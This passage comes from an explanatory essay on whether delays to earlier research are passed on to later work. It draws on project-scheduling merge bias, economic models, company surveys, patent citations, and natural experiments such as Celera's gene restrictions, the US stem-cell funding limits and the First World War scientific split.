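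A delay compounds along a chain only if losses like these occur at one stage after another. Suppose the breeders' one-month delay grows to a year, and a seed company that was waiting for their results loses its staff and needs another six months to replace them. The total delay is then eighteen months. If the company had eighteen months of other work to finish first, the delay would not spread any further.

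### When the dates are uncertain

So far every task has had a known duration. In real projects durations are uncertain, and a plan can be too optimistic even if every estimate in it is right on average. Suppose two inputs each take either one year or three, with equal chance, so each takes two years on average. A project that needs both can start after one year only if both are quick, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it starts after three years, so the average wait is 2.5 years. Alternative inputs have the opposite effect, because the project needs only one of them to be quick.

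| Number of inputs | Average wait if the project needs all of them | Average wait if any one will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 2.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 | 3.0 years | 1.0 year |

Project managers call the extra wait for required inputs "merge bias", because it arises where parallel paths merge. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives an example in which two tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the chance that both do is only 36%. With a third such test, the chance that all three finish on time falls to 22%.

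GAO also describes the schedule for a US Coast Guard ship, the third National Security Cutter, which had 3,920 activities left in February 2011. A review two months earlier had identified a single risk. The milestone that worried the shipbuilder most was already five days behind, and 57 preceding activities converged on it. Even if each of those activities had independently had a 99% chance of being on time, the chance of all 57 being on time would have been only 56%.

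PERT gives each task a range of possible durations, but its standard calculation uses only the path that is longest on average, so it leaves out merge bias. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a case in which PERT made a manager's chances of finishing on time look very good when they were very poor. The error is large when several parallel paths have similar average lengths and vary a lot. Planners can now avoid it by simulating a project many times with random durations.

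Merge bias does not make a delay grow. In the project with two uncertain inputs, a strike that added six months to one of them would raise the average wait from 2.5 years to 2.875. That increase is 0.75 of the original delay, because the delayed input is last, or tied for last, in three cases out of four. With four inputs, the fraction is about 0.56. So a project that needs more inputs starts later on average, but a delay in any one of them adds less to the wait.

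The ratio of average delays can still exceed 1. Suppose two inputs that always took two years become unpredictable and now take one year or three. Neither is late on average, but a project that needs both starts six months late on average. Dividing that six months by the inputs' average delay of zero would give an infinite ratio. In each case, however, the project is no later than the later of its inputs.

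These calculations also assume that delays to different inputs are independent. If a shortage of technicians slows both inputs and a good supply speeds both up, the average wait for the pair falls back to two years. When tasks run in sequence, a shared cause makes the total time less predictable, because good and bad luck no longer cancel out. Ten such tasks still take 20 years on average, but if a single cause affects them all, they take either 10 years or 30.

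In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) report evidence of such shared causes. They compare how long projects took with the range that independent tasks would have produced. In one group of five projects, two fell in the bottom 1% of the range and one in the top 1%, which is very unlikely if the tasks were independent. In a group of nine, eight would have missed a date they had a 90% chance of meeting, according to PERT, mainly because people had underestimated the tasks from the start.

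Because PERT assumes independence, its estimate of the chance of meeting a date also depends on how finely the planner divides the work. *Activity Subdivision and PERT Probability Statements* shows that splitting up tasks can raise or lower that estimate.

### Industries that depend on each other

Industries can also depend on each other in a loop, and here economists do find a multiplier. Charles Jones's *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011) gives an example in which theft or poor technology makes electricity expensive, so banks and builders produce less. New dams then become harder to finance and build, which reduces the supply of electricity further.

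The size of the effect depends on intermediate goods, the things that firms use up in making other things, such as steel and electricity. Let *a* be their share in production. If a problem directly cuts output by 1%, firms also have 1% fewer intermediate goods to work with, which cuts output by another *a*%. That leads to a further cut of *a*²%, and so on. The total loss, in per cent, is

1 + *a* + *a*² + … = 1/(1 − *a*)

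Jones puts *a* at about 1/2, so the loss doubles to 2%. The economy also produces machines and buildings, and including them raises the multiplier to 3. A country with twice the productivity of another would then produce eight times as much, compared with 2.8 times without intermediate goods.

This multiplier enlarges losses of output, not delays. Suppose chip designers need software that runs on the previous generation of chips, and one generation is a year late. The software is then up to a year late, and so is the next generation of chips. The delay doesn't grow as it passes around this loop, whereas each round of lost output adds to the earlier losses. Lower output can still cause a lasting slowdown, and therefore a growing delay, if a poorer economy spends less on research.

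The "weak links" in the title are closer to the waiting rule. Jones calculates a firm's output with a formula that can make inputs easier or harder to substitute for one another. Suppose one input is at its full level of 1 and another is at only 0.25. If the firm can freely replace one with the other, output is their ordinary average, about 0.63. As substitution gets harder, output falls to 0.5, then to 0.4, and finally to 0.25, the level of the scarcer input. The firm is then like a project that has to wait for the last input to arrive. Jones notes that the effect is often smaller than expected, partly because firms can usually substitute to some extent.

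### Inventions as combinations

A project plan starts from a fixed list of tasks, but in research the list grows as people combine existing ideas into new ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares this process to plant breeding, in which breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a numerical example in which researchers combine pairs of ideas to produce new ones. A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, researchers gain 49 new ideas, and the total of 149 ideas offers 6,076 untried pairs. The number of ideas grows roughly exponentially for five rounds and then much faster. If one of the first hundred ideas were missing, researchers would lose 99 pairs in the first round, or about one useful idea, and more in later rounds.

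Weitzman argues that growth is ultimately limited by how many potential ideas people can turn into something usable, not by how many they can think of. If he is right, researchers have plenty of other combinations of ideas to work on while one idea is missing, so overall progress may hardly slow. But any invention that needs the missing idea still has to wait.

Some inventions may be almost impossible to reach without a particular earlier invention. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, wrote a program that invents electronic circuits. It started with a single type of logic gate and randomly combined as many as twelve existing circuits at a time. If the result came closer than earlier circuits to one of a list of goals, such as adding two numbers, the program kept it as a component for later circuits. Most circuits had little use as components,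 but a few became parts of many others. After the program found a circuit for OR, which outputs 1 if either of its inputs is 1, it soon found versions with three, four and five inputs.

Arthur and Polak gave the program a short list of goals related to addition, and within 64,000 steps it produced a circuit that adds 8-bit numbers. One of the goals was a full adder, which adds two binary digits and a third carried over from the previous column. When they removed that goal, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. With the goal in place, it occasionally found the 2-bit adder before the full adder, because partial solutions to one were useful for the other. So the program did not always need a finished full adder first, but it did need the partial solutions it found while working towards one.

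Arthur and Polak removed the goal permanently instead of postponing it, so this is not evidence that delays grow. They also acknowledge that people rarely invent things by combining parts at random. An engineer who knew how column addition works could design a full adder on purpose.

*How much can we influence the rate of innovation?* (Fink and Reeves, 2019) examines how many products people can make with only some of the components. If they have *n* out of *N* components, chosen at random, the chance that they can make a product with *c* different components is roughly (*n*/*N*)^*c* when *n* and *N* are much larger than *c*. For small numbers, the paper uses an exact formula, which gives a child who knows half the alphabet an 11% chance of knowing all three different letters in "banana" and a 0.7% chance of knowing all six in "orange".

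An earlier paper, *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2016), shows what this means for a single missing component. It analysed 56,498 recipes that use 381 ingredients between them. A cook with only a third of the ingredients can make 597 of the recipes. Losing cayenne would rule out about 40 of those, but a cook with all 381 ingredients would lose 7,950. Cocoa appears in fewer recipes overall, but they tend to be simpler, so it is more useful than cayenne when few ingredients are available. By the same logic, a building block that few projects need today may hold up many more later.

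The number of products with *s* components that need a given component grows roughly as *n*^(*s* − 1), where *n* is the number of components people have. When *n* doubles, a missing component blocks about twice as many two-component products and sixteen times as many five-component ones.

The number of blocked products grows, but none is held up for longer than the original delay. If cayenne comes a year late, it makes no recipe more than a year late. Recipes do have less slack as the kitchen fills up. For a six-ingredient recipe that needs cayenne, the chance that the cook has the other five ingredients is about 3% when the kitchen has half of all ingredients, and 59% when it has nine tenths. At first, most recipes that need cayenne are also waiting for something else, so cayenne can often be late without holding them up. Later, cayenne is often the only ingredient missing, and the pass-through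 ratio for those recipes rises towards 1.

These models probably overstate the damage, because in them a product can't be made if even one component is missing. In practice, another component can sometimes be substituted, as a cook who runs out of cayenne can often use chilli powder.

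## How much does later work depend on earlier discoveries in other fields?

Inventions don't come with a list of the earlier discoveries they depended on, so economists have had to identify these indirectly. Some surveyed companies that brought new products to market. Others counted the citations in patents, or traced drugs back to the grants that paid for the science. The company surveys come closest to measuring a delay, because executives had to say whether a product would have come later without the research.

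### Asking the companies

In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1991) surveyed 76 large American firms in seven industries. He asked their research executives what share of the new products and processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 they could not have developed "without substantial delay" if academics had not done the relevant research in the 15 years before the launch. He defined a substantial delay as a year or more.

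The average answer was 11% of products and 9% of processes, but industries differed widely. The last column of the table gives the average time between the last academic finding a firm needed and the launch.

| Industry | Dependent products | Dependent processes | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 27% | 29% | 8.8 |
| Instruments | 16% | 2% | 4.2 |
| Metals | 13% | 12% | 9.8 |
| Information processing | 11% | 11% | 7.0 |
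| Electrical equipment | 6% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Chemicals | 4% | 2% | 6.8 |
| Oil | 1% | 1% | no reliable data |
| Average | 11% | 9% | 7.0 |

The executives judged that their firms could have developed a further 8% of products and 6% of processes without recent academic research, but only with much more time and money. Mansfield thought that in practice many of these would have come substantially later too, because trying to develop them without the research would not have been worth the cost.

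The seven-year lag is not itself a delay. Some of it may be slack, if a firm left a finding unused while it finished other work, but Mansfield did not ask whether this happened.

Mansfield asked firms how much longer the dependent products would have taken without the research, and their answers averaged at least nine years. He used eight in his calculations to be cautious. He attributed the delay largely to incentives. Companies often saw little direct use for such research, and even when they did, they often could not keep the profits for themselves.

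The firms were imagining that the academic research was missing rather than late. A late finding should not delay a product longer than a missing one would, so their answers put a rough upper limit on the delay. If universities had done no research for 15 years, the period in Mansfield's question, and if the nine-year figure is accurate, the 11% of products that depended on the research would have had a pass-through ratio of 0.6. The 81% in neither category would have been delayed by less than a year, a ratio below 0.07. Averaged over all new products, the ratio would be between about 0.07 and 0.17. The higher figure assumes that every product in the milder category would also have been delayed by nine years.

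A shorter halt could have a higher ratio. If universities stop for one year, a firm that would need nine years to get the finding elsewhere will wait for the universities, and its product will be a year late unless it has slack. Substitutes therefore make the ratio fall as a delay gets longer, whereas slack makes it rise. A one-year halt might delay the other 81% of products by anything from nothing to eleven months, and Mansfield's one-year threshold doesn't distinguish between these cases. These answers are compatible with Clancy's guess of 0.25 for a one-year pause in science, and with almost any other figure below 1.

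All of this depends on executives' guesses about what would otherwise have happened. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed the survey for a congressional committee. In *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return*, Webre (1993) called the survey's central question very subjective because research is notoriously hard to time. He thought slightly different wording might have brought the answers closer to those of earlier studies. One of these, by Gellman Associates, examined 121 innovations from 1953 to 1973 and found that about 7% came from inventions conceived at universities. Mansfield's question was broader because it included products for which a university supplied only a necessary piece of knowledge.

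Webre also pointed out that Mansfield had left out the students whom universities train while doing research, whom many analysts consider the universities' most important contribution to industry. Martin and Tang (2007) warn in *The benefits from publicly funded research* that such surveys concentrate on large firms and rely on research managers who may be biased or may not know the whole history, such as whether an engineer got the key idea from a conference talk.

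Mansfield (1998) updated the study and described the overall results as very similar to the first ones. The update, also titled *Academic research and industrial innovation*, covered 77 firms from 1986 to 1994 and replaced the oil industry with machinery. AcaWiki's short summary of the update, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, gives the dependent share as more than 10% and adds that the lag had become significantly shorter.

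Martin and Tang say that a larger German survey confirmed Mansfield's results, but its figures look lower to me than that suggests.

Beise and Stahl surveyed 2,300 companies for *Public Research and Industrial Innovations in Germany*. They counted firms, whereas Mansfield counted products. Fewer than a tenth of the innovating firms had introduced at least one innovation between 1993 and 1995 that they would not have developed without public research. Those products made up about 5% of all sales of new products. Beise and Stahl's test was also stricter than Mansfield's, because it excluded products that firms would still have developed without public research, but, for example, two years later.

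### Patents that cite other patents

A patent lists earlier patents that are relevant to the invention. If battery patents often cite coating patents, battery makers probably draw on what coating researchers know. Economists can add up these citations to map which technologies build on which, and then check whether a busy period in one field leads to a busy period in the fields that build on it.

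Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr studied US patents in *Innovation network* (2016) and found that upstream innovation explains 14% of the variation in innovation among downstream sectors, according to *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023). This figure doesn't measure how much downstream sectors depend on upstream ones. A sector might be unable to do anything without electricity, but if the supply never varied, electricity would explain none of the variation in innovation.

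Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, raise another difficulty, which is that the number of patents in a field changes slowly and so is easy to predict from the previous year's number. They therefore studied growth rates, which vary much more, using 9.8 million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017 in about 650 technologies.

For each technology, Pichler and colleagues averaged the growth of the other technologies it cites, giving more weight to those it cites more often. When this average was high, the technology tended to grow quickly too, over one, five and ten years. When the researchers redirected the citations at random, the correlation fell to about zero.

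Their model is close to Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, but each field also draws on the knowledge of other fields:

d*K*ᵢ/d*t* = *θ*ᵢ · *R*ᵢ^*α* · ∏ⱼ *K*ⱼ^(*βW*ᵢⱼ)

*K*ᵢ is the stock of knowledge in field *i*, *R*ᵢ is its research effort, and *θ*ᵢ and *α* describe how productive that effort is. *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of field *i*'s citations that go to field *j*, including those to itself. The exponent *β* measures how much existing knowledge matters in total. In the long run, a field's growth rate *g*ᵢ is the sum of a part from its own growing effort and a part from the growth of its sources:

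*g*ᵢ = *αλ*ᵢ + *β* · Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*g*ⱼ

where *λ*ᵢ is the growth rate of its research effort. Pichler and colleagues estimate *β* at 0.85 for one-year growth rates and 0.94 for ten-year ones. So if all of a field's sources grow one percentage point faster, the field itself grows almost one point faster.

They do not calculate delays, but the model implies a pass-through ratio. Suppose the other fields that field *i* cites all fall a year behind and stay there, while its own effort grows as before. In the long run, the ratio is the part of its growth that comes from other fields, divided by that part plus the part from its own effort:

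ratio = *β* · Σ *W*ᵢⱼ*g*ⱼ / (*αλ*ᵢ + *β* · Σ *W*ᵢⱼ*g*ⱼ), summed over all fields *j* except *i*

This ratio is below 1 as long as the field's own effort is growing. If all fields grow at the same rate and field *i* makes half of its citations to itself, the ratio is between 0.74 and 0.89 for the estimated values of *β*, so a one-year delay in every other field sets field *i* back by about nine to eleven months. If only one source is a year late, and it accounts for 5% of field *i*'s citations, the field falls behind by about one month.

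These ratios are probably too high, because fields can grow together without one depending on the other. When demand for mobile phones rises, companies file more patents on batteries, screens and radio circuits at the same time, and the model would count this as dependence. It also implies that faster growth in research on medical diagnosis and surgery would do more for multipurpose hand tools than faster growth in research on the tools themselves, which seems implausible.

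A forecasting test gives somewhat better evidence. Pichler and colleagues fitted the network model to data up to 2002, forecast the number of patents in each field for 2003 to 2017, and compared its errors with those of standard forecasts based only on each field's own past. When the model used no data from after 2002, its percentage errors were 20 points smaller on average, and it did better for 63% of technologies. When they gave it the actual later growth of each field's sources, the gain was 28 points, and it did better for 86%. The larger gain is weaker evidence for an upstream effect, because anything that moved all the fields together after 2002 would contribute to it. The model also keeps the list of technologies fixed, so it leaves out the arrival of new ones, which is when a missing building block might matter most.

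Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues studied how long innovation takes to spread between sectors. They analysed the abstracts of 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021, grouped into 128 sectors, and used similarities in the text to measure how closely sectors are related. They estimated that when neighbouring sectors unexpectedly become more innovative, a sector's own innovation rises within about five years, and then the effect disappears. When a sector's links to others unexpectedly become stronger, the effect takes more than five years to appear but lasts longer.

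If losses work like gains in reverse, a short interruption upstream would reduce downstream patenting for a few years, after which it would return to normal. That pattern fits a one-off delay better than one that keeps growing. If the links between fields broke, for example because researchers in two fields stopped reading each other's work, the damage would start later and last longer. But the results are measured in numbers of patents and don't show whether a sector later makes up the patents it lost, so a pass-through ratio can't be calculated from them.

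### Drugs and the grants behind them

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main US government funder of medical research. In 2025, after calls to cut its budget by 40%, Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat published a study in *Science* of what might have been lost if the agency had been that much smaller in the past. As Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, they used reviewers' scores of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 to identify the bottom 40%, which a smaller agency would not have funded. They then looked for links between these "at-risk" grants and drugs that regulators approved later.

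Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* gives the counts for the 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023:

| Link to NIH research | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges NIH funding | 40 | 7% |
| A patent acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 | 2.5% |
| Highly linked to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |
| Cites research from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |

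This design avoids one of Webre's objections to Mansfield. Mansfield's figures cover all academic research, but a budget cut removes only some of it, and Webre expected unknown researchers just starting out to lose funding, not the well-known ones whose work companies use. The *Science* study covers the grants that reviewers ranked lowest, and many of those are also linked to drugs.

The 51% figure is easy to misread, as the *Times Higher Education* headline shows. Patents can cite many papers, and one from an at-risk grant is enough for a drug to count. Suppose a third of all NIH-funded papers came from at-risk grants. A drug whose patents cited five randomly chosen NIH-funded papers would then have an 87% chance of citing at least one from an at-risk grant, even if none of the five had been essential. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH* goes further, describing the science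 that would have lost its funding as "crucial" for drugs such as Gleevec and Truvada, which the citation links alone cannot establish.

They also don't give a pass-through ratio. Without the at-risk grant it is linked to, a drug might have arrived on time, ten years late, or never. The cut would also have been a lasting slowdown, so even if we knew how long it would have delayed one drug, we couldn't tell how it would have affected later ones.

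Martin and Tang report that Toole (1999) found that a 1% increase in the stock of public basic research eventually leads to 2.0% to 2.4% more new compounds on the market. Like Jones's multiplier for intermediate goods, this is an effect on the amount of output, so it isn't evidence that delays are amplified.

### Why a link is not proof of necessity

The patent for a cancer drug might cite a paper about a protein because the company's chemists built the drug on that paper, or because a lawyer added it to show how the new molecule differs from older ones. Even if the chemists used the paper, another laboratory might have published the same result a few months later. Or the company might have had to wait two more years for the protein's structure anyway, so the paper could have appeared up to two years later without delaying the drug. In the last three cases, losing the paper would have delayed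 the company little or not at all.

Citation habits also differ between fields and change over time. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues note that firms may leave earlier inventions out of their patent applications for strategic reasons, and that an application's outcome can depend on the examiner. The problem may be smaller for drugs, because patents and citations are plausibly more informative in the life sciences than elsewhere, according to Sampat's *Taking Stock*.

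Citations can also miss real dependence. Mansfield mentions a form of nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, used to work out the structure of molecules, that began with research at Stanford and Harvard and became indispensable in many chemical laboratories. A chemist who uses a spectrometer every day has no reason to cite in a patent the physicists behind it or the professor who taught her to use it. If the spectrometer had come five years late, her work might have been late too, but a citation count would not show that dependence.

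Sampat (2011), in *The Impact of Publicly Funded Biomedical and Health Research*, describes a 1976 study in which Comroe and Dripps used expert opinion to choose the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine. They identified 529 key articles behind these advances, and 40% of the articles reported basic research unrelated to any clinical problem. So medicine draws heavily on work done for other reasons. But the experts chose with hindsight, and an article can be key to an advance even if a different one would have served as well.

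To learn how long the later work would have waited, researchers need cases in which people lost access to an input, or evidence of how soon someone else would have supplied it. The order of events can also help. Sampat describes a study of heart attack treatments by Heidenreich and McClellan (2003), which found that doctors often changed their practice before the formal trials. Where doctors had already adopted a useful treatment, a late trial would not have kept it from their patients. But doctors also learn from trials which treatments don't work, so a year's delay in a trial might have left patients on a useless drug for another year.

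## What happened when a building block was held back?

Sometimes a law, a contract or a war cuts some researchers off from an input that others can still use. Economists can compare the two groups in what they call a natural experiment, which is more reliable than asking executives to imagine a world without academic research. In several of these cases, researchers who lost access did between a sixth and two fifths less follow-on work than expected. In one case, their follow-on work did not measurably fall. Only one of the studies provides much evidence on how long the later work was delayed.

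### Genes that Celera sequenced first

Two groups raced to sequence the human genome in the late 1990s. The public Human Genome Project put its sequences online within 24 hours of producing them. Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, began sequencing in 1999, published an incomplete draft in February 2001 and then stopped.

Celera restricted the use of its data on genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look up a sequence on its website or order a free DVD, but they could not pass the data on, and they needed a licence to develop a product. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it. The project had sequenced all of them by 2003, so no gene stayed restricted for more than about two years. Drug companies knew this and still paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for early access, which suggests that a delay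 of up to two years mattered to them.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. She counted later papers connecting each gene to a trait or disease, as earlier researchers had connected the HTT gene to Huntington's disease. She also checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used the gene.

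| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Celera's terms explain only part of this gap, because public scientists had first targeted genes of known medical value, and the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. When Williams controlled for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, the gap in later papers shrank from 0.88 per gene to 0.33. Across all her measures, she estimates the loss from the restrictions at 20% to 30%.

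She also followed individual genes over time. The number of papers per year on a gene rose as soon as the gene became public, then stayed at about the new level until her data ended in 2009. It did not spike above that level in the first year or two, as it would have if scientists had saved up results or hurried to make up for lost time.

Her last comparison comes closest to measuring a pass-through ratio. It uses only Celera genes, of which 1,047 became public in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Earlier papers on a gene did not predict when it became public, so the extra year of restriction was close to random. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of papers per year. But in 2008, the genes that became public later still had statistically significantly fewer known links to traits or diseases.

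Williams then compared the first group in each year with the second group one year later, and found no significant difference in any year. The results are therefore consistent with an extra year of restriction putting knowledge about a gene permanently one year behind, a ratio of 1.

The sample is small, so that test cannot rule out a ratio somewhat below or above 1. By 2009 the plain difference between the groups was no longer significant either, which might be noise or the start of some catch-up.

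A ratio of 1 would also be surprisingly high, because Celera never withheld the genes completely. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research throughout, though Williams suggests that unclear terms put some of them off. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. To get a licence, companies had to describe their ideas to Celera, which was developing its own genetic products and could have copied the ideas.

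The effect on genetics as a whole may have been much smaller. Suppose 100 geneticists each drop a Celera gene and write a paper about a public gene instead. Celera genes then have 100 fewer papers and public genes have 100 more, so the gap between them grows by 200 even though the total hasn't changed. Williams warns that her estimates could include this kind of switching.

Celera may also have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. The public project originally aimed to finish in 2005 but changed its target to 2003 after Celera announced its plans, and many observers think Celera caused the change. If so, even the genes Celera restricted became free to everyone sooner than they would have without it. The estimated loss compares what happened with a world in which Celera sequenced the genes just as early and gave them away.

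### Patents on genes and mice

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that on average gene patents had no quantitatively important effect on later research or commercial investment, even though a patent usually lasts about 20 years and Celera's restrictions lasted only two.

They first compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They then used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes success partly a matter of luck. Comparing patented genes with all other genes would have been misleading, because the patented ones already looked more valuable before anyone patented them. With Celera, the bias was in the opposite direction and made the restrictions look more harmful than they were.

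The results may differ because patent applicants have to publish what they claim. Other scientists can read and share a patented sequence, whereas Celera's contract controlled the data themselves. Whatever the reason, a legal claim on a building block does not always slow down the people who use it.

In mouse genetics, researchers gained access to a building block instead of losing it. The chemical company DuPont held rights to some genetically engineered mice, including mice bred to develop cancer. In the late 1990s it signed agreements with the NIH that let academic scientists use the mice on easier terms. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray et al., 2016) compared papers about the mice covered by the agreements with papers about other engineered mice.

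According to Williams, a 2008 draft of the study found that citations to papers on the newly opened mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to the others. This implies that the restrictions had kept citations 17% to 29% lower than they would have been with open access, close to the loss for Celera's genes. The draft also found evidence that restrictions had reduced the variety of experiments.

So opening access increased the amount of later research, and probably its range. But we can't tell from the rise in citations when scientists would otherwise have reached any particular result. A laboratory that started using the cancer mice in 2000 might have made its discovery two years earlier with free access, or might have used another mouse and made the same discovery in the same year.

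### American limits on stem-cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The work is controversial because the cells come from embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research only on human embryonic cell lines that already existed. Most were of little use for treating patients because they were contaminated with mouse cells.

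Scientists mostly lost funding they had expected rather than funding they already had. In 2000, under President Clinton, the NIH had invited grant applications for research on human embryonic stem cells, but it had not awarded any grants. Bush's policy was the first to provide federal funding for this research. It also let scientists use private or state money on any cell line, although a laboratory that worked on newer lines had to keep that work physically separate from its federally funded research.

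Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect through citations to 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. To estimate how American research would have developed under a different policy, they compared it with research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Like human embryonic stem cells, RNA interference was a 1998 breakthrough in which Americans had led, but Bush's policy did not affect it.

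Suppose the American share of new papers on RNA interference fell from 50% to 45% as other countries expanded, while the American share of stem-cell papers fell from 50% to 30%. The drop in RNA interference suggests that the stem-cell share would have fallen about five points without the policy, so the policy's estimated effect would be the other fifteen points.

Furman and colleagues found that American work building on the early stem-cell papers fell 35% to 40% below its expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American output recovered between 2004 and 2007.

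The recovery was strongest at elite universities, where researchers caught up almost completely with their expected output. Work with foreign co-authors also suffered less than purely American work. Harvard and other leading institutions raised large sums from private donors, and private funding in these years was probably about as large as public funding. New Jersey became the first state to pay for research projects in December 2005, too late for state money to explain the start of the recovery.

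These researchers found ways around the policy, much as some geneticists had ignored or evaded DuPont's terms for its mice. In both fields, scientists with more resources were better able to get around the restrictions. The same restriction might therefore cause a longer delay in a field that has only small, poorly funded laboratories.

But American output returned to its expected level, which would not by itself make up for the work already lost. Three years at 37.5% below that level would amount to about 13.5 months of lost work. A discovery that depended entirely on American laboratories would then come 13.5 months late if the field stayed the same size. If the field had tripled by the time the discovery was due, the delay would be about 4.5 months, because researchers would get through the missing work faster. Dividing these delays by the three-year restriction gives ratios of about 0.4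 and 0.1. The real figures could be higher or lower, because Furman and colleagues did not measure the date of any discovery.

Patients can also benefit from treatments developed in other countries. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries generally increased their commitment to this research, although they spent much less than the United States. A project that moved from Boston to London would count as an American loss in the study even though the work continued. Some American researchers switched to animal or adult stem cells. Furman and colleagues did not use those fields as their main comparison because Bush's policy was probably pushing people into them.

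### The scientific split of the First World War

The First World War interrupted scientific exchange between countries in many more fields, and for longer. From 1914, scientists in Germany and its allies lost most contact with colleagues in Britain, France and other enemy countries. Foreign journals arrived late or not at all. After the war, Allied scientists excluded Germans and Austrians from conferences and international organisations until the mid-1920s.

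In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this split to study what happens when scientists lose access to each other's newest results. They compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had relied on leading research from their own country. Both groups lived through the war, but the first lost access to more of the research it used. Simply comparing science before and after 1914 would show little about the effect of lost access, because the war also killed researchers, emptied laboratories and moved people into weapons work.

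Citations to recent work from the other side fell. Scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The harm therefore seems to depend heavily on which results are missing, and counting lost papers would not show this because it gives minor and major results equal weight.

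The titles of papers from the two sides also became less similar, which suggests that their research was diverging. Decades later, the Cold War separated Soviet and Western mathematicians in a similar way.

This drift makes a delay hard to define, a problem that also arises in Conjecture's argument about GPT-2 and GPT-3. German chemists who stop reading French papers may reach the milestone they were working toward ten years late, or never, and reach others instead. Two separate communities may also try more approaches than a single one would. The fall in high-quality work suggests that any such benefit did not make up for the loss, at least in the fields that had depended most on foreign research.

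### Do fields regain lost ground?

In all these cases, some of the people affected could still work on the problem in another country or with other funding, which a complete halt would prevent. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched the history of other technologies for halts that had ended in rapid catch-up from an overhang.

He examined several hundred graphs. Many came from a database of 135 technologies, most of which had figures for cost and production over time. Others came from 21 case studies that AI Impacts collected for an earlier project on sudden jumps in technology. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the later growth had to come from better inputs. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and then allowed again.

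The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War moved engineers and factories to other work. Drivers set a new record in 1947 but made little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, the war and the aircraft industry produced the jet engine, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend.

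The graph for optical cables looked even more like an overhang. Their performance stopped improving for a time and then jumped back to the old trend. But the pause happened because engineers needed three separate advances at once before the next generation of cables would work. Particle accelerators had similar pauses when existing designs reached their limits. These cases show that a trend can recover after a pause, but nobody imposed these pauses on the engineers.

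Alcohol seemed a promising case, because the United States banned it in 1920 and allowed it again in 1933, while industry elsewhere kept improving. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after Prohibition. Americans drank less afterward, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Heninger concluded that catch-up after an outside halt is uncommon, and offered some reasons:

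- **Governments rarely lift a ban completely.** In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different sources. Scientists replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later. Some of these have since been relaxed, but the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt.
- **Investors and workers leave.** A ban makes a technology look like a bad bet. Investors may return quickly when it ends, but students who chose another career usually don't.
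- **The inputs may stop improving too.** Makers of jet engines did not need racing drivers as customers. A supplier that sells mainly to the halted industry has less money to spend on better products.

He also pointed to nuclear power, where the cost of building reactors fell during the 1960s and then rose steeply as safety rules tightened. Supporters say looser rules could bring costs back to their 1960s level, about a tenth of today's. None of them expect costs to fall straight to where the old trend would have led by now, about a millionth of today's. Heninger accepted that the trend would probably have ended anyway.

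Several readers disagreed with his conclusion. One thought most of his examples were good examples of overhang. Another said nuclear power has a real overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. That reader expected only partial catch-up if the rules changed, because the industry had never developed the workers, mines and factories it would otherwise have had.

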